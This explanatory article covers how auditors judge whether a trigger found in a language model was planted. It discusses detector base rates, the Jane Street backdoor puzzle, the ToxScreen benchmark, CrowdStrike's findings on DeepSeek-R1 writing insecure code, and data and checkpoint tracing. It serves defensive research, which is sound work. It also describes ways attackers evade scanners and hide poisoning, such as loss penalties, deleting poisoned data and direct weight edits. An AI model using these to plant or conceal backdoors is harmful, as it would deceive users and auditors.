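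An attacker who knew the exact statistic did much better. When Khilar added it to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed in all eight models, while the backdoor still worked every time and clean accuracy didn't change. A similar penalty against activation matching weakened the one backdoor the researchers tested. Even the weakest penalty reduced the share of triggered prompts that activated the backdoor from 100% to less than half.

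Bullwinkel and colleagues haven't published a comparable test. An attacker could train the prompt's tokens to attend to the trigger, or vary the wording of the target so that entropy stays high and the answers differ. Either change would weaken a signal that the scanner uses, but nobody has measured how much that change would also weaken the backdoor.

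## Judging whether a discovered trigger was planted

Suppose a scan of a language model returns a short phrase that reliably sets off an odd behavior. How much this should worry an auditor depends on how many harmless phrases the same scan would return. It also depends on what the auditor can learn from sources other than the finished model, such as its training data and earlier versions.

### Base rates

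A model might have 10 million candidate associations, one of which is a planted trigger. A detector that always flags the planted trigger and wrongly flags one benign association in 10,000 would flag about 1,000 benign associations along with it. The chance that any given flagged association is the planted trigger would then be about 0.1%.

These figures are illustrative. Nobody has counted the rare associations in a large model or measured how often a detector flags matched controls. The general formula, with P planted and B benign associations, is

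chance that a flagged association is planted = sP / (sP + fB)

where s is the share of planted triggers that the detector flags and f is its false-positive rate. Each row below changes one number in the example.

| Change | Benign associations flagged | Chance that a flagged one is planted |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| detector catches only half of planted triggers | 1,000 | 0.05% |
| ten planted triggers | 1,000 | 1% |
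| 100,000 candidates | 10 | 9% |
| 1 billion candidates | 100,000 | 0.001% |
| one false alarm per million | 10 | 9% |
| one false alarm per 10 million | 1 | 50% |

A second test on the flagged associations helps only if its errors differ from the first test's. If the first test wrongly flags about 1,000 benign associations, and the second wrongly flags one in 1,000 independently of the first, about one will remain. But two tests that check for near-certain output will both wrongly flag a memorized software license.

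An average false-positive rate can also mislead. Suppose 1,000 of the benign associations received as much training as the trigger, and the detector flags half of them. That adds 500 false alarms, but a developer who measured the rate on ordinary associations would still report one in 10,000.

The example also assumes that the model contains a trigger. If only one model in 1,000 does, the chance that a flagged association is planted falls by roughly another factor of 1,000.

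### The Jane Street puzzle

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in four models. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion parameters, and the fourth was a small warm-up model. Entrants had the weights of all four and an online service that returned the large models' answers and activations. They knew every model had a backdoor but not what it did.

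The organizers published the results in May. Two entrants, tushard in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* and Kruger (2026) in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, relay them. Their accounts agree on the number of solvers, and Kruger puts the number of entrants at about 100. In March, Kruger had claimed to have solved every model.

| Model | Solved by | Official trigger and behavior | Kruger's answer in March |
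|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | about 15 | first 15 digits of pi; recites the golden ratio in English | "You are The Dormant One." |
| Large model 1 | 3 | a Game of Life board; works out the next board | "Current date: October 2025" |
| Large model 2 | nobody | not disclosed | "You are Edward Earth." |
| Large model 3 | nobody | not disclosed | "You are The Dormant One." |

The Game of Life is a grid of live and dead cells that changes step by step according to how many live neighbors each cell has.

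### What entrants mistook for triggers

Kruger's main test was to ask a model to say "I hate you" 100 times, a request inspired by Anthropic's sleeper agents. All three large models normally refused but complied when his phrase was in the system prompt, which holds a developer's standing instructions. For model 1, he also tried other months of 2025 and October of other years, and none worked, so the date looked as specific as a planted trigger.

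After the announcement, he concluded that the models had been adopting whatever role the prompt suggested. The organizers' update describes similar mistakes. Many entrants had found that saying "hello claude" made the DeepSeek models claim to be Claude, a known behavior unrelated to the backdoors. Others had used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) or had noticed that model 3 sometimes wrote in German.

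Kruger's date controls changed the phrase but kept the same model, so they couldn't show whether the backdoor caused the effect. Running the same phrases on the public DeepSeek-V3 would have been a better test. He had also logged more than 5,000 results, and among that many, a one-in-1,000 coincidence should turn up about five times.

A similar false lead came from a request to write a login function. Model 1 normally compared hashed passwords, but it compared them as plain text when the system prompt was "Current year: 2025." The effect disappeared when tushard removed the colon or changed the year to 2026. However, "Hello." also produced it, while "bananas" did not. *What i found in my attempt in solving the challenge* originally presented these results as a "backdoor-like trigger family". They may only show that the model was about equally likely to write the function in either of two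 common ways, so almost any change to the prompt could change which one it wrote.

The same entrant found that a request formatted as a software command made model 2 answer in an unusual format. The effect was repeatable, but the prompt also worked on model 1, so it didn't reveal model 2's particular backdoor.

zxsimon's *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models* describes the most instructive mistake, which a two-person team made despite much better controls. The team suspected that the large models' hidden behavior was to repeat a word endlessly: "ODE" for model 1, "Secret" for model 2 and "REF" for model 3. A gradient-guided search found a string that set off each repetition. The same search failed when the team swapped the words between models, and it found no reliable strings for the public DeepSeek-V3.

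The answer was wrong for at least model 1, whose planted behavior is to play the Game of Life. The controls had ruled out weaknesses that the public model already had, but not accidental ones created by the fine-tuning. The team had also chosen each model's word by exaggerating that model's weight changes, which may explain why the word was hard to produce in the other models. The team's answers for models 2 and 3 remain unconfirmed.

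The team also tried a probe like Anthropic's for sleeper agents. Harmless strings unlike ordinary text scored about as well as real triggers. This is weak evidence because zxsimon gives no figures, but the original study lacked this kind of comparison.

### What the public base models added

Entrants identified the warm-up model as a modified copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a public model from Alibaba. Only the weights in its feed-forward parts had changed. Several entrants exaggerated the change by computing

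W(α) = W_base + α · (W_suspect − W_base)

An α of 0 gives the public model, and an α of 1 gives the suspect one. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, by saladino93, reports that the model consistently recited "one point six one eight", the start of the golden ratio, at an α of about 5 and produced gibberish at 10. This method reveals the target behavior without requiring a guess about the trigger.

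Because zxsimon's team knew the target output, they could search for inputs that produced it. The search started from random tokens, yet the strings it found contained words such as "pi" and "digit". The public model provided a further check. When saladino93 asked for the first 100 million digits of pi, the public model declined, while the warm-up model gave the golden ratio.

In the large models, only attention weights had changed. For model 1, saladino93 found the main directions of change in each layer and ranked the vocabulary by how closely each token matched them. Tokens containing "O" and ".O" stood out in layers 3 to 5. Given these tokens, Google's Gemini model helped suggest prompts made of small grids. When prompted with a three-by-three board, model 1 counted each cell's neighbors and wrote out the next board correctly. Model 2 treated the same board as a drawing, and so did model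 1 when the words "Solve this:" came first.

Kruger had used nearly the same method and had seen the same tokens, but he discarded them as noise and kept "October", which looked more meaningful. Khilar's weight-based method replaces this kind of judgment with a measurement, but using it here would have required several clean fine-tunes of DeepSeek-V3.

Comparing the two models one token at a time was less useful. In *Warmup task*, fremko ran every token in the vocabulary through the warm-up model and the public one, and no token stood out as a trigger, which is unsurprising if the backdoor responds to a subject or a run of digits. In the search by zxsimon's team, the best single token, a version of "PI", didn't set off the behavior, but a two-token string containing "pi" did.

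### Why mentions of pi set off the warm-up model

According to the organizers, the warm-up trigger was broader than they intended and often fired on general mentions of pi. A participant in ricsonc's thread *Frequently Asked Questions / General Support* found that the exact digits hardly worked, though the test prompts may have differed from the format used in training. The participant tried six versions of pi, with 10 to 15 decimal places, under two system prompts. The model never recited the golden ratio when it always chose the most likely token, and did so in eight of about 1,200 attempts when it sampled its answers. Casual mentions of pi, and even of pie, worked better.

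The participant suggests the cause was that the organizers changed only the feed-forward weights. They left attention, which combines information from several tokens, unchanged, so the feed-forward parts could respond only to what the public model's attention already collected, such as the general idea of pi. saladino93 more cautiously blames the difficulty of making any fine-tune so specific.

The training data offers another possible explanation. If it contained no near-misses, such as other questions about pi with ordinary answers, nothing in training discouraged the model from responding to the whole subject. Retraining the model with near-misses, and separately with changes to its attention weights, would help decide between these explanations.

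A trigger's precision is a poor sign that it was planted. Mentions of pi worked so widely that saladino93 at first doubted having found the right trigger. Kruger's date, which had nothing to do with the backdoor, seemed much more precise. Khilar calls an input like "pi" a "trigger-equivalent token" because fine-tuning on one trigger probably makes similar inputs work too. Such an input can be good evidence of a backdoor even if no poisoned document contains it.

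### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

The *ToxScreen* collection of backdoored models lets researchers test detectors on known triggers. In the 2026 LessWrong post *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues say they think a backdoor deserves attention if the model keeps its capabilities and otherwise behaves reasonably, because a developer would reject a model that didn't.

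They also argue that a defender has to know what harmful behavior to look for. Their example is the phrase "Respond Spanish:", a harmless instruction that works much like a backdoor. A model contains so many links like this between phrases and behaviors that a search for all of them would mostly return harmless ones.

This narrows the search and so reduces false alarms, but it determines whether a trigger's effect is harmful, not who planted it. The search would miss the Jane Street backdoors, because reciting the golden ratio harms nobody, and it would include a harmful natural backdoor. That may suit a company deciding whether to release a model, but an investigator looking for an attacker also needs to know who planted the trigger.

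Many of the collection's own backdoors don't meet the criteria. The preprint by Hughes and colleagues reports the strongest result for each of 24 combinations of model and harmful behavior, and the attack success rate reached 80% in only 11 of them. Some models also misbehaved without the trigger. One poisoned 12-billion-parameter Gemma model complied with 45% of harmful requests that contained no trigger.

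As a side effect, poisoned models also differed from clean fine-tunes by up to ten points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the scores, while those that made answers negative raised them. A defender could treat an unusual score as a warning, but harmless training on gloomy text might also shift it.

These side effects made the planted trigger harder to pick out. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trigger "pls" made the model answer 97% of harmful requests, but half of the random tokens tested worked at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to stop refusing, the planted trigger ranked only 345th. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high success rate shows that an input can bring out the behavior, but not that somebody planted the input.

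Gradient-guided searches never recovered a planted trigger in these experiments. Measuring how strongly the input and the weights jointly affect refusal worked better. In their LessWrong post, Hughes and colleagues report a 42% recovery rate when they combined this with a direct measure of refusal. The post describes a scan of 12,000 random tokens and the preprint describes one of about 24,000, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

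*Backdoor Challenge Announcement* (ArianVR) describes a newer contest with seven versions of a very small model, five of them clean decoys and one with an undisclosed trigger. The organizers say that every open-source scanner they tried passed all seven as clean, and that several rated a clean model as more suspicious than the backdoored one. These are the organizers' claims about their own puzzle, but the design at least measures both missed backdoors and false alarms.

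### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

With a commercial model, investigators may have no confirmed answer to check their judgment against. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on DeepSeek-V3, wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive. Without such mentions, 19% of its programs had serious vulnerabilities, compared with 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused about 45% of coding requests on behalf of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

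Mentioning Tibet therefore added about eight insecure programs per hundred. By comparison, the planted trigger in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini models raised the share from about 15% to about 88%. An attacker would normally want a larger effect than R1's, though a weakly trained backdoor could produce a small one.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. It suspects, but has not established, that training R1 to follow the Chinese government's political line taught the model to associate certain words with something negative, and that this association made its code less secure. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment.

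There are at least three others:

- The model may have learned the link from ordinary web text, with no political training involved. Other models trained on similar text should then show the same gap.
- R1's code may vary in quality whenever a prompt contains unusual details, much as model 1 handled passwords differently after "Hello." Place names and religious groups that are equally rare but not politically sensitive should then have similar effects. CrowdStrike also tried many wordings, and the most striking of many results tends to overstate the real effect.
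- Somebody may have planted the behavior. The training data might then contain examples that pair the sensitive words with insecure code.

Outsiders can test the first two explanations with the public weights. To test CrowdStrike's political explanation, they could fine-tune R1 to discuss the sensitive subjects openly and see whether the gap in code quality closes. If it does, that would support the explanation, but the fine-tuning could also close the gap by weakening a planted backdoor. DeepSeek could learn more by testing versions of the model from before and after its political training and by searching the training data for examples that pair these subjects with poor code.

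### Tracing the training data

A developer who still has the training data can search it for the suspicious phrase and the output it triggers. The search may show how often the model saw the two together and which websites or contractors supplied the examples. If the phrase comes from the footer of a company's web pages, the association has an innocent explanation. If it appears in unrelated articles on many new websites, always followed by the same command, an attack is much more likely.

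Searching the training data for the exact trigger can miss its source. *ToxScreen* includes a backdoor that researchers test with the name "Joe Biden", although the training data contains only variants such as "POTUS Joe", so the developer would also have to search for related names. According to the LessWrong post by Hughes and colleagues, an attacker may also delete the poisoned examples after training. An attacker who edits the weights directly needs no poisoned documents. An unsuccessful search is therefore weak evidence that nobody planted the trigger.

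A reader may not recognize an attack even after finding the right documents. *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (Schneier, 2026) describes research in which a small dataset of old bird names gave a model a 19th-century worldview. A hobbyist could innocently assemble the same data that an attacker would use on purpose, so evidence of intent would have to come from elsewhere, such as messages between the people who prepared the data.

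### Comparing checkpoints

Developers usually save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They can test the phrase on each one to find when the association appeared. If it is absent after 40,000 training steps and present after 42,000, they can begin by searching the text used in between. They should measure the probability of the output, because a model may learn an association gradually before it shows up in ordinary answers.

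An outsider can often make a rougher comparison between a fine-tuned model and its public base, as the puzzle's entrants did. If only the fine-tuned model has the association, the fine-tuning probably introduced it, which narrows down who could be responsible. Auditors can also exclude associations already present in the base model from the base-rate calculation, but only if they trust that model.

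The comparison also has to account for how much fine-tuning changed the weights overall. Once Khilar adjusted for this, the method no longer flagged any of six clean models and still detected every backdoor.

A checkpoint comparison says little about intent, because harmless fine-tuning leaves the same kind of record as planting a trigger.

### Retraining without the suspect documents

The most direct way to find out whether certain documents caused a behavior is to train the model again without them. In *ToxScreen*, where "pls" produced the target behavior far more often than other tokens did in a poisoned model, Hughes and colleagues found no comparable outlier in the matched clean model, so the poisoned examples must have been responsible.

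A good version of the experiment would also remove an equal number of random documents in a separate run and repeat both runs with different random seeds. Otherwise, the developer might mistake ordinary variation between training runs for the effect of the documents.

If the behavior survives the removal of the suspected documents, they may still have contributed to it. Suppose 500 documents teach the same association, and the developer finds and removes 200. The remaining 300 could be enough to teach it, since 250 were enough for the trigger in the experiments by Souly and colleagues.

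Retraining a large model from the beginning would be very expensive. A developer who knows roughly when the association appeared could instead restart from the last checkpoint without it and leave out the suspect documents. This would cost much less if the association appeared late in training.

Even a successful experiment identifies only the cause of a behavior, not the intent behind it. Leaving a company's product pages out of training would remove its product description from the model just as reliably as leaving out poisoned pages would remove a backdoor. To establish intent, an investigator needs to know who added the documents, what they expected the model to learn and whether they tried to hide it. In the Jane Street puzzle, the entrants showed that fine-tuning had introduced the golden-ratio behavior, but only the organizers could say that they had meant the digits of pi to trigger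 it, rather than every mention of the number.
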